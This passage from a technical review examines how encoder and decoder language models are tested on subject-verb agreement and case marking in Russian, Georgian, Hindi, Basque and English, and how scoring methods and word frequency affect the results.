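| Noun, number | 91.7 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 51.7 | 34.8 | 98.0 |
| Noun, gender | 83.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 52.5 | 36.5 | 98.0 |
| Noun, person | 86.4 | 86.9 | 93.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 52.7 | 39.6 | 100.0 |
| Genitive, number | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 92.0 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 98.0 |
| Genitive, gender | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 42.6 | 51.4 | 98.0 |
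| Genitive, person | 87.8 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 80.5 | 76.0 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 62.2 | 39.2 | 98.0 |
| Clause, number | 90.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 80.7 | 38.4 | 26.0 | 98.0 |
| Clause, gender | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 82.9 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 27.1 | 100.0 |
| Clause, person | 92.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 54.1 | 32.4 | 98.0 |
| With attractor, number | 92.7 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 69.1 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 49.1 | 40.1 | 100.0 |
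| With attractor, gender | 88.4 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 70.3 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 54.7 | 34.4 | 98.0 |

ruRoBERTa is the best encoder on most rows but never reaches the human level. Person errors with noun subjects are surprisingly hard. A noun always takes a third-person verb, so a model can reject "I" and "you" forms without working out the subject's number or gender, yet mBERT accepts almost a third of them.

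The scoring may explain part of this weakness. First- and second-person forms are rarer in writing, so a model's vocabulary probably splits them into pieces more often. The uncorrected score is then too high for these forms, because the model can use some pieces of a word to predict the others. Dividing by the number of pieces raises their score further, because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict and improve the average. Decoders don't have the first problem, but Taktasheva and colleagues divide their scores in the same way, and the smaller version of mGPT, a multilingual decoder, also scores only 74.2% on this row. Rescoring the pairs with Kauf and Ivanova's correction and without the division would show how much of the weakness comes from the scoring.

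Taktasheva and colleagues report that adding an attractor can lower accuracy by up to 10 points, citing three decoder families as examples. In their detailed results, however, the largest drop for any of the 25 models, compared with ordinary noun subjects, is 5.8 points, for number in the smallest bloom decoder. Among the encoders, DistilBERT loses 5.4 points on number and mBERT loses 2.3. On gender, mBERT and all the XLM-R, ruBERT and ruRoBERTa models do better with an attractor, by 2.3 to 5.9 points.

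An attractor is unlikely to help a model, so the two sets must differ in other ways. They consist of different sentences, and those with an attractor are probably longer because they need at least one more noun. The models generally did better on longer sentences. Isolating the attractor's effect would require testing the same sentence with and without it.

### Why two encoders score near chance

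RemBERT and mDeBERTa also scored near chance when Taktasheva and colleagues tested them on minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Japanese. A lack of grammatical knowledge is unlikely to explain the low scores. A model with no knowledge of agreement should get about 50% right, and with 1,000 pairs, luck would rarely move that by more than three points. mDeBERTa got only 26.0% right for number with clausal subjects, so it gave the wrong sentence the better score in about three quarters of the pairs. A clausal subject takes a singular verb, so these errors all replace a singular with a plural. A constant preference for plural endings, regardless of the subject, would produce such a result.

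mDeBERTa's training suggests where such a preference could come from. Like ELECTRA, it learned to spot replaced pieces, not to fill gaps. Pseudo-perplexity needs a gap-filling layer, and if the released model has no trained one, the software may fill it with random numbers. RemBERT did learn to fill gaps, but it uses separate vectors for reading pieces and for predicting them. Most applications don't need the prediction vectors, so the public copy may lack them. Both explanations are inferences, but anyone could check them by giving the models a few easy gaps to fill.

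Kauf and Ivanova's results show how much the method can matter. The smaller BERT's score fell from 92.4% to 50.7% when they hid everything to the right of the target. The model was the same in both tests, but it had never been trained to predict words with so much of the sentence missing. A fairer test of mDeBERTa would use either the output it was trained to give, which is the probability that a piece is a replacement, or a probe on its vectors, a method that worked well for ELECTRA.

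### Newer models and more languages

Jumelet and colleagues tested only decoders on MultiBLiMP. The largest Llama 3 model and the largest Gemma 3 model both averaged 90.2% accuracy across the 101 languages. They scored 99.0% and 98.6% on English, but only 81.1% and 78.3% on the languages rarest on the web. Goldfish, a family of small decoders each trained on a single language, averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages it covers, slightly more than either large model on the same languages. Models further trained as chat assistants scored about three points lower than base models of the same family and size.

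For encoders, the best source is *HPLT 3.0*, which added masked scoring to the MultiBLiMP code and tested 40 of its languages. It compares XLM-R with mmBERT, a multilingual encoder from 2025, and with new GPT-BERT models for single languages. GPT-BERT learns both to fill gaps and to predict the next word, so one can score the same network as an encoder or as a decoder:

| Language | XLM-R | mmBERT | GPT-BERT as encoder | GPT-BERT as decoder | Goldfish (decoder) |
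|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| German | 97.7 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Russian | 97.3 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| Ukrainian | 97.0 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 95.9 |
| Hebrew | 90.3 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Georgian | 89.7 | not tested | 95.1 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| Welsh | 87.6 | 86.8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 92.2 |
| Northern Kurdish | 80.9 | 84.2 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 94.7 |

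GPT-BERT does better as an encoder in 33 of the 40 languages and worse in four. This is the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of model, because the network and its training text are the same. Part of the advantage may come from words after the verb that indicate its number.

mmBERT beats XLM-R in 20 of the 38 languages where both have scores and loses in 14, so the newer multilingual encoder is not clearly better at agreement. The comparison leaves out ModernBERT and EuroBERT, two other recent encoders. *mmBERT* (2025) does compare its model with EuroBERT, which covers 15 languages, but on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which don't isolate agreement.

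XLM-R's 97.3% on Russian is well above its results on RuBLiMP. The corrected scoring may explain some of the difference, but the choice of sentences also matters. For RuBLiMP, Taktasheva and colleagues kept only sentences that none of their 25 models seemed to have seen in training, judging by the probabilities of each sentence's least probable pieces. This filter lowered XLM-R's overall score by about 10 points. MultiBLiMP has no such filter, and *Copy First, Translate Later* calls it "fairly simple".

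Encoders also do well in Romanian. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, November 2026) adjusts each sentence's score for word frequency and length. On the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP, the encoder RoBERT scored 98%, and three decoders trained on large amounts of text scored 94% to 96%. On a new set of Romanian sentence pairs that test several kinds of agreement, RoBERT scored 97.6%. A small GPT-BERT trained on only 10 million words of video captions scored 67.5% on the same set, so models need a lot of text to learn agreement.

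Large models now handle agreement well enough that researchers use it as a control. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 decoders on several areas of Ukrainian grammar and included 300 pairs for subject-verb agreement, where a low score would point to a fault in the test. The models averaged 95.1% on agreement but only 15.3% on the vocative case. The control was less reassuring for three small instruction-tuned models, which scored between 79% and 89%. The sentences were also short and came from templates.

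Babarytskyi and colleagues also scored every pair in two other ways. Dividing each sentence's score by its number of pieces lowered the agreement average to 88.6%, which supports the suspicion that this step makes RuBLiMP understate what its models can do. Asking the models which sentence was correct gave an average of 83.8%. Across all pairs, ten of the 19 models nearly always chose the same letter after the two sentences were swapped, so their answers had little to do with grammar.

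### What a forced choice hides

For "The keys ___ on the table", a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.21 and "is" 0.20 gets the same credit as one that gives them 0.40 and 0.0001. A model that gives them 0.0002 and 0.0001 also passes, even if its most probable word is "lies", which is itself an agreement error.

Jumelet and colleagues therefore also report the average of

ln P(correct sentence) − ln P(incorrect sentence).

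If only the verb's probability differs, the three examples have margins of 0.05, 8.3 and 0.69. The margin of 0.05 shows the near tie, but the margin of 0.69 doesn't show that both verb forms are improbable in the third example. To detect that, one would have to add up the probabilities of all singular verbs and of all plural verbs that could fill the gap.

In their decoders, margins were largest for person errors, perhaps because first- and second-person subjects are usually pronouns, a small and familiar set. Attractors reduced the margin, but distance between subject and verb did not. Nouns that matched the subject increased it. The margin also shrank when the correct form had more pieces than the incorrect one. These scores are sums of logarithms, and each extra piece adds another negative term, so splitting a form lowers its score here, whereas it probably raises the score in RuBLiMP's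 averages.

Even if a correct sentence is much more probable than its corrupted version, the difference doesn't give us a threshold for judging single sentences, because a correct sentence with rare words can be less probable than an incorrect one with common words. This fits Wang and colleagues' results for decoders, whose sentence probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect sentences much better within pairs than across all the sentences.

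## Comparing probabilities: case errors

In an agreement test, the subject usually determines which of two verb forms is correct. Case is harder to test because the right form of a noun depends on its role in the sentence, and in some languages also on the tense of the verb. There are often more than two forms to compare, and each wrong form would be right in some other role. The Georgian dative *bavshvs* ("child"), for example, is wrong as the subject of "draws a picture" but right as the object of "sees".

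### Three forms of a Georgian noun

Georgian has seven cases, and three of them mark subjects and objects. Gallagher and Heyer illustrate the system with a father and a house:

| Tense | Sentence | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | *Mama sakhls ashenebs* ("Father builds a house") | nominative | dative |
| Past | *Mamam sakhli aashena* ("Father built a house") | ergative | nominative |
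| Perfect | *Mamas sakhli aushenebia* ("Father has built a house") | dative | nominative |

The nominative marks the subject in the present and the object in the other two tenses. A model therefore has to consider the noun's role and the verb's tense together.

The test sentences come from a Georgian treebank of 3,013 sentences. Gallagher and Heyer searched it with Grew, a query language for finding grammatical structures. One query finds every verb with an ergative subject and a nominative object. A program then hides the noun and looks up its other forms. According to the *Tutorial* for Grew-TSE, Gallagher's software for such tests, these forms come from a list of all the word forms in the treebank. The ergative is so rare that a native speaker had to help create some of the forms.

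This produced 370 items in seven sets. One set has 70 nominative subjects of verbs without an object. The other six have 50 items each and cover the subjects and objects of the three patterns in the table. A model passes an item only if it gives the right form a higher probability than both wrong ones, so random guessing would score 33%.

Gallagher and Heyer tested five encoders and two decoders. For the encoders, they computed the probability of the hidden noun given the rest of the sentence (the word level) and a score for the whole sentence. The decoders got only the sentence score, since they often reach the noun before the verb. The table averages the nominative and dative sets and gives the ergative results at both levels, in percent:

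| Model | Nominative, word | Dative, word | Ergative, word | Ergative, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 90 | 54 | 26 | 14 |
| XLM-R large | 93 | 55 | 34 | 18 |
| HPLT-BERT-ka (Georgian only) | 98 | 72 | 40 | 18 |
| mBERT | 97 | 39 | 8 | 14 |
| RemBERT | 65 | 24 | 14 | 26 |
| GPT2-geo (decoder) | – | – | – | 16 |
| mGPT-ka (decoder) | – | – | – | 84 |

At the word level, the encoders averaged 88.6% on the nominative, 48.8% on the dative and 24.4% on the ergative. (The paper's discussion gives 32.3% for the dative, but 48.8% follows from its table of results.) The noun's role made almost no difference, with averages of 88% on nominative subjects and 89% on nominative objects, and 50% on dative subjects and 48% on dative objects.

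With only 50 ergative items, each item changes the score by two percentage points. The Georgian-only encoder scored 40%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%, so it is not reliably better than guessing. mBERT's 8% is clearly worse than guessing.

### A default to the nominative

A program that always chose the nominative would score 100% on the nominative sets and 0% on the others. mBERT's scores are fairly close to this. RemBERT's three word-level scores average 34%, no better than such a program's, so there is little sign that it uses the sentence. This fits the earlier suspicion that the public copy of RemBERT lacks trained prediction vectors.

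Gallagher and Heyer also looked at the wrong answers. When the dative was right and a model missed it, the model preferred the nominative 83.2% of the time. For missed ergatives, the figure was 74.4%. When a model missed a nominative, it preferred the dative to the ergative 79% of the time. If these shares hold for the word-level tests, the encoders' choices were roughly as follows:

| Correct form | Nominative chosen | Dative chosen | Ergative chosen |
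|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Dative | 43% | 49% | 9% |
| Ergative | 56% | 19% | 24% |

The encoders predicted the ergative about ten times as often when it was correct as when the nominative was correct. Their predictions therefore depend on the sentence, but usually not enough to overcome their bias toward the nominative. An encoder can score below chance and still have learned something about the rule. The average probabilities support this, since the correct case had the highest average in every set, although a few very confident predictions can dominate an average.

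Gallagher and Heyer suggest that the models do best on the most frequent cases. Their treebank has 11,438 nominatives, 10,034 datives and only 475 ergatives. Frequency plausibly explains the poor results on the ergative, but it hardly explains why the dative scores 40 points below the nominative when datives are only 12% rarer.

The total counts may be the wrong measure, because Georgian datives also mark indirect objects and go with postpositions such as "in" and "on". Counting only subjects and direct objects would test the explanation better. One would also need to know which verbs are in each set, because the published queries specify case but not tense. The set with dative subjects may therefore include verbs such as "have" and "love", whose subjects are dative even in the present.

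Word pieces may also favour the nominative. *Mama* ("father") has no ending in the nominative, while the dative is *mamas* and the ergative *mamam*. If a model's vocabulary splits *mamas* into *mama* and *s*, its word-level score is

P(*mama*) × P(*s* | *mama*),

with the rest of the sentence visible in both factors. This can never exceed P(*mama*), so the nominative wins whatever the grammar requires. Gallagher (2025), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Transformers via Treebank Querying*, describes the same problem with "jog" and "jogs" and argues that tests should exclude such pairs. The Georgian paper doesn't mention excluding them. Nouns like *bavshvi*, which have an ending in all three cases, are less vulnerable.

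Gallagher and Heyer checked whether accuracy depended on the number of pieces in the target noun and found no significant correlation for any case. But this bias depends on the difference in length between the competing forms, which they didn't measure. mBERT splits the target nouns into 4.1 pieces on average and has the lowest ergative score, while the Georgian-only encoder splits them into 1.4 and has the highest. The two encoders also differ in training data, so this is only weak evidence of the bias.

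Some of the nominative items may have two right answers. Gallagher and Heyer use *bavshvi tchams* ("The child eats") as an example of a verb without an object. Georgian can leave out a pronoun subject, so the dative *bavshvs tchams* is also grammatical and means "He eats the child". Items like this would lower the score of a model with perfect grammar. The encoders did slightly worse on the set without objects (85%) than on the other nominative sets (89% to 91%).

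### How the sentence scores were computed

The encoders did much worse at the sentence level, averaging 61% on the nominative, 20% on the dative and 18% on the ergative. This is probably because Gallagher and Heyer multiply the probabilities from left to right, as for a decoder, instead of hiding each piece and leaving the rest visible. When Kauf and Ivanova hid everything to the right of the target in English agreement tests, the smaller BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

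The software may have a more serious problem. In Grew-TSE's *Source code for grewtse.evaluators.evaluator*, one function scores a sentence with an encoder by adding one piece at a time. As written, it never removes the old gaps and always reads the prediction at the first one. To score "picture" in "The child drew a picture", it would give the encoder "The ___ child ___ drew ___ a ___" and look up the probability of "picture" in the gap after "The". If the published scores come from this version, the encoders' sentence-level results are not evidence about case. The word-level function and the function for decoders don't have this fault.

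mGPT-ka's results are therefore more trustworthy. Besides its 84% on ergative subjects, it scored 78% on dative subjects, 100% on dative objects and 97% to 100% on the nominative sets. Most of the items must be sound, since a model could hardly do so well otherwise. With 1.3 billion parameters, mGPT-ka is more than twice as large as any other model in the study, and its developers fine-tuned it on Georgian, English and Russian. GPT2-geo has 124 million parameters and scored 16% on the ergative. The two decoders differ in both size and training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Gallagher and Heyer also caution that models may have seen the treebank sentences during training.

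Gallagher's thesis also tests encoders on the Polish genitive, which replaces the accusative on the object of a negated verb. Across its experiments on Polish, German and Georgian, small models trained on one language tended to do better than larger multilingual ones, and the models scored lower on rarer constructions.

### Fitting the verb to the case in Hindi and Basque

A test can also keep the noun's case fixed and change the verb, as Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) did for Hindi in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. A Hindi subject takes the ergative marker *ne* only if the verb has an object and is perfective, meaning that it presents the action as complete. The Hindi for "The bull eats their carrot" has no *ne* and ends in the habitual *khata hai*. With *ne* after "bull", the verb must be the perfective *khayi hai* ("has eaten"), which agrees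 with the feminine noun for "carrot". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one.

They used templates and a vocabulary of about 300 words to generate six sets of 1,000 pairs each. Three sets have *ne* and three don't, and the object ranges from "carrot" to "their friend's carrot". Ten people who reported Hindi as their first language checked a small sample of the pairs.

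The 18 models, five of them encoders, averaged 87.3% accuracy. The largest version of XLM-R did best, at 93.1%. Longer objects between *ne* and the verb did not generally lower accuracy. Nearly every model was significantly above chance on all six sets, but mBERT was significantly below chance on the three with *ne*, because it gave the habitual verb a higher probability even there.

Frequency doesn't seem to explain mBERT's preference. Kryvosheieva and Levy counted 641 perfective and 515 habitual verbs in a Hindi treebank, and 284 and 190 in its clauses with subject-object-verb order. This was a single treebank, though, and mBERT's training text may have had a different balance. The scoring method could also cause the preference. If mBERT's vocabulary splits habitual forms more often than perfective ones, and the scoring hides one piece at a time, the habitual forms get too high a score,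 as Kauf and Ivanova showed for split words in general. Comparing the number of pieces in the two forms would be an easy check.

mBERT was thus the weakest encoder on ergative subjects in both languages. In Georgian it put the noun in the nominative, and in Hindi it chose the verb form that goes with an unmarked subject. Either way, it treated the sentence as if it followed the more common nominative pattern. The Hindi results for the other models are much better than the Georgian ones, but the tests are not equally hard. The Hindi test has two candidates instead of three, and *ne* is a separate word that always signals the same thing.

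Kryvosheieva and Levy's Basque tests concern agreement but also depend on case. In *Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen* ("The salesman prepared the tomatoes"), both nouns end in *-ak*. This ending marks the ergative singular on "salesman" and the plural of the absolutive, the case of a direct object, on "tomatoes". The auxiliary *zituen* has to match a singular subject and a plural object, so choosing it requires working out which noun is the subject and which is the object.

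The models averaged 74.1% on eight Basque sets, and the largest XLM-R was significantly above chance on all of them. The models did worst on sentences with an indirect object, which takes the dative. A Basque treebank has 1,021 indirect objects but 8,595 subjects. Frequency is a more convincing explanation here than for the Georgian dative, because Basque uses a separate set of auxiliaries when there is an indirect object, and a model can learn them only from these rarer sentences.

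### Objects and prepositions in Russian

RuBLiMP has much larger sets than the Georgian study. In most of its case errors, a noun has the wrong case for the word that governs it. In "An astronaut slept in zero gravity", for instance, Taktasheva and colleagues change *v nevesomosti* to the instrumental *nevesomost'yu*. The verb in "Silicon dioxide has polymorphism" requires the instrumental *polimorfizmom*, which they replace with the genitive *polimorfizma*. In other pairs, a modifier no longer matches its noun, as when *v etom rajone* ("in this district") becomes *v etogo rajone*. The encoders chose the correct sentence in these percentages of pairs:

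| Wrong case on | ruBERT base | ruRoBERTa | DistilBERT | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after a preposition | 95.8 | 97.8 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Accusative object | 93.8 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Genitive object | 93.2 | 94.3 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 98.0 |
| Instrumental object | 78.7 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
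| Noun after a noun derived from a verb | 92.1 | 96.0 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Modifier of a noun | 88.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 92.7 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| *Sam* ("self") | 95.5 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 87.8 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |

The multilingual encoders had more trouble with accusative and genitive objects than with nouns after prepositions. There are few prepositions, and they usually stand close to their nouns, whereas checking an object requires finding the verb and identifying the case it takes. The students who checked the data rejected 12.5% of the accusative pairs, but invalid pairs don't explain the low scores, since ruBERT and ruRoBERTa scored above 93% on the same set.

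Other differences are harder to explain by grammar. mBERT beats ruBERT by 11 points on instrumental objects, although ruBERT was trained only on Russian and is far ahead on the other two kinds of object. ruRoBERTa is the best encoder in most rows but the worst on modifiers. Each model has its own vocabulary and splits different endings. RuBLiMP's scoring is sensitive to these differences, so some of the reversals may come from the scoring method.

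The rules also leave some pairs easier than intended. Taktasheva and colleagues say they exclude nouns with modifiers, but their example for accusative objects is "We will describe our axiomatization", where "our" is also in the accusative. A model could reject the corrupted version because "our" and the noun don't match in case, without knowing which case the verb requires.

RuBLiMP's published scores can't show whether Russian encoders also default to the nominative, because they combine items where the wrong form is nominative with items where it isn't. The same default may explain why Babarytskyi and colleagues' decoders mostly got the Ukrainian vocative wrong, since the nominative is its usual competitor.

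RuBLiMP also has no pairs with a subject in the wrong case, although the paper's overview lists case among the features of subject-predicate agreement. For Russian subjects, the evidence still comes from the classifiers in *Morph Call*, which may have been detecting a shortage of nominative words. Comparing probabilities would avoid that problem. One could hide the pronoun in *Kak vy vidite situatsiyu v Rossii?* and compare the probabilities of the nominative *vy*, the accusative *vas* and the dative *vam*. All three are short, common words that a tokenizer is likely to keep whole, so differences in splitting would probably not affect the result.

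## Separating grammar from familiar words and frequent forms

A model that gives "The dogs bark" a higher probability than "The dogs barks" may have identified a plural subject, but it may also have seen "dogs" and "bark" together many times, or prefer "bark" everywhere because it is more common than "barks". Marvin and Linzen raised the last possibility in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), noting that a model might prefer singular verbs regardless of the subject because those forms are more frequent. Surface baselines like those in *Morph Call* show how well such shortcuts work for classifiers, but tests that compare probabilities need other controls.

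An easy way to control for frequent verb forms is to test each verb with both a singular and a plural subject. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), a model passes an item only if it chooses "knows" after "The farmer near the clerks" and "know" after "The farmers near the clerk". A model that always prefers "know" gets half of the sentences right but passes no items, while random guessing passes a quarter of them. This doesn't control for familiar word pairs, however, since "farmer knows" and "farmers know" may both be common.

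### Many verbs instead of a few

Most templates use only a few verbs, so a high score may depend on which verbs the researchers picked. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) tried about a thousand verbs in each sentence. They started with a list of 3,562 and kept those whose two present-tense forms are both single tokens in the model's vocabulary. This left 980 verbs for one version of the larger BERT, and 1,265 for RoBERTa and the decoder GPT-2.

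They computed two scores. The first is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable, with every verb counting equally. The second weights verbs by their probability in the sentence:

Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)],

where both sums run over all the verbs. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. A test that uses only "to be" gives it full marks. With equal weights it scores 0.5, because it gets "exist" wrong. The weighted score is 0.7, the chance that a verb drawn from the model's own predictions has the right form.

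| Position of the verb | BERT, usual test | BERT, equal weights | BERT, weighted | RoBERTa, usual test | RoBERTa, equal weights | RoBERTa, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Inside a clause after "said" or a similar verb | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
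| After an object relative clause with "that" | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP sentences | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The equal-weight scores are nearly always below the usual ones, so the usual verbs make the models look more consistent than they are. The weighted scores are mostly higher because the models do better on verbs to which they assign high probability. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT wrongly gives "like" a higher probability than "likes", so it loses a third of the marks in the usual test. But its most probable verbs are "meets", "encounters" and "sees", which are all correct.

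BERT is weaker at agreement with unlikely verbs. After object relative clauses, it scores over 94% on the verbs in the top 90% of its probability, but under 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%. Verbs that improbable are often both rare and absurd in the sentence, and the test then compares two tiny probabilities, so these results can't show whether rarity or absurdity causes the errors. Researchers still pool verbs in this way. For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up probabilities over about 1,100 verb pairs to look for the parts of a model that handle agreement.

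### Real words in meaningless sentences

Newman and colleagues varied the verb but kept the rest of the sentence sensible. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) replaced every content word. They filled nine of Marvin and Linzen's structures with random words of the right type, drawn from 2,636 nouns and 444 verbs, to produce sentences such as "The gift in the origins reflects". Each structure had 10,000 sentences, half with singular verbs and half with plural. Any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number to the subject.

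BERT still did well on simple sentences, on coordinated verbs and on verbs inside relative clauses, but its accuracy fell close to chance when a phrase with an attractor separated the subject from the verb. That is much lower than Goldberg's 83% on nonsense sentences, but Goldberg's figure covers sentences of different structures, while in this test every noun between the subject and the verb is an attractor.

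BERT also failed on sentences like "The prisons insist the surprise happens", which have no attractor. Lasri and colleagues suspected that it treated "the surprise" as the start of an object, as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons". When they added "that" after the first verb, BERT succeeded. The same ambiguity may explain why BERT did surprisingly badly on "The mechanics said the author laughs" in Goldberg's test, and why the equal-weight scores are so low in this construction.

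In a second experiment, they replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences, keeping its grammatical number. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject made little difference to BERT's performance. Replacing the verb did much more damage, and so did replacing words just before it, such as "chase" in "The mouse that the cats chase runs". If familiar pairs like "dogs bark" explained BERT's success, replacing the subject should have hurt about as much as replacing the verb. BERT therefore seems to depend less on familiar subjects than on familiar words next to the verb, even when those words belong to another clause.

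BERT often did better on intact Wikipedia sentences than on Marvin and Linzen's. Wikipedia was part of its training text, and the study interprets the difference as a sign of memorisation. But BERT would also be more familiar with Wikipedia's vocabulary and style, even in sentences that were not in its training text.

Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested English speakers online with 540 sentence pairs and kept the answers of 270 participants, who had to choose between sentences such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings". Like BERT, they made more mistakes when the sentences were meaningless, especially those with an attractor. BERT's accuracy dropped more than people's in sentences with an attractor, while people had more trouble than BERT with verbs inside a relative clause. Across the nine meaningless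 structures, BERT's accuracy tracked people's fairly closely, with an R² of 0.65. A drop on nonsense therefore doesn't show that a reader lacks the rule, though BERT's larger drop suggests that it relies more on familiar wording than people do.

### Setting the frequencies in training

All these tests use models that were already trained, and the text they were trained on differs in many ways from one word to the next. For *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained their own BERT models on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they could count how often each word appeared and change those counts.

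First they checked whether the model needs to have seen a subject and a verb together. They tested it on 23,298 natural sentences and on 7.5 million meaningless ones, which combined 200 nouns and 336 verbs with 56 sentence frames. For comparison, they calculated the errors of two simple strategies, which choose the more frequent verb form or the form that occurred more often with that subject. The error rates, in percent, were:

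| Strategy | Natural, pair seen | Natural, pair unseen | Meaningless, pair seen | Meaningless, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| More frequent subject-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A model that had only memorised pairs would have to guess on unseen ones. BERT got more than 82% of unseen pairs right even in meaningless sentences, two points fewer than for seen pairs. This is the best evidence from an encoder against the "dogs bark" explanation. The gap is larger in natural sentences, at 5.5 points, but unseen pairs probably also contain rarer words.

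The frequency of the verb forms mattered far more. In meaningless sentences, BERT erred in 2.2% of cases when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and in 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. "Combat", for example, is also a noun and occurs 102 times as often as "combats".

To find out whether frequency causes these errors, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put back a set number. In one series of models, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times. The models made fewer errors on verbs that occurred more often. In another series, one form occurred 100 or 1,000 times while the other varied from 1 to 10,000. The models made more errors on the fixed form as the other form became more common. Since nothing else about the verbs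 had changed, frequency must have caused these differences.

They then used two probes to find where the process fails. One used the vector at the hidden verb to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. The other used the vector of a visible verb to predict whether that verb was singular or plural, with the subject hidden. For rare verbs, the two probes' error rates added up to roughly the model's error rate. So the model may well have learned the rule but not that a rare form such as "combats" is singular. It needed some 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn this.

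That account fails when one form is much more common than the other. The verb probe did equally well regardless of the competing form's frequency, yet the model's choices shifted towards the more common form. Either the model has the rule and frequency overrides it, or it doesn't apply a rule to these verbs at all, and Wei and colleagues do not determine which.

A model can make such errors even if it has learned the agreement rule. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the subject being singular, and "combat" is 30 times as common with plural subjects as "combats" is with singular ones. The relative weights are then 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "combats" and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 for "combat", so the best prediction is the wrong form. If the two forms were equally common, the same model would choose correctly. On this view, frequency causes errors when the model is somewhat uncertain about the subject,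 which is also when attractors cause them.

Noun frequency seems to matter less. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) found no relation between a noun's frequency and models' accuracy on it, although the frequencies covered four orders of magnitude. Some nouns were still consistently easier than others across tasks and models. The two findings can both hold because the model chooses between two forms of the verb, and the noun is the same in both sentences.

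No one seems to have run the same experiment on case in an encoder. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld come closest, with decoders trained on artificial languages that mark case by rule. In sentences with an object, these decoders chose the right subject marking in 96.6% of pairs, but Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld did not vary the frequency of individual word forms.

### Teaching a model a new noun

An invented word has never appeared with a verb in a model's training text. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught the invented words "wug" and "wugs" to the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a decoder that accepts pictures as well as text. They added one new vector for each word and froze the rest of the model. The model couldn't use the final *-s* because it received each word as a single unit, without its spelling.

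In one condition the model learned from 30 short texts that revealed whether a new word was singular or plural, such as "Several wugs". In the other it learned from captioned pictures of one or two imaginary creatures. The captions were identical except for the new word ("Look at the wug", "Look at the wugs"), so only the pictures showed which word was plural. The test sentences, such as "The tiny wug near the cars jumps", had up to three attractors, with 700 sentence pairs for each number of attractors.

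Both models chose the right verb more often than chance at every level, however they had learned the words, but they did better with real nouns. Accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4% on words learned from pictures, 67.4% with pictures of a different creature, and 69.5% with pink blobs.

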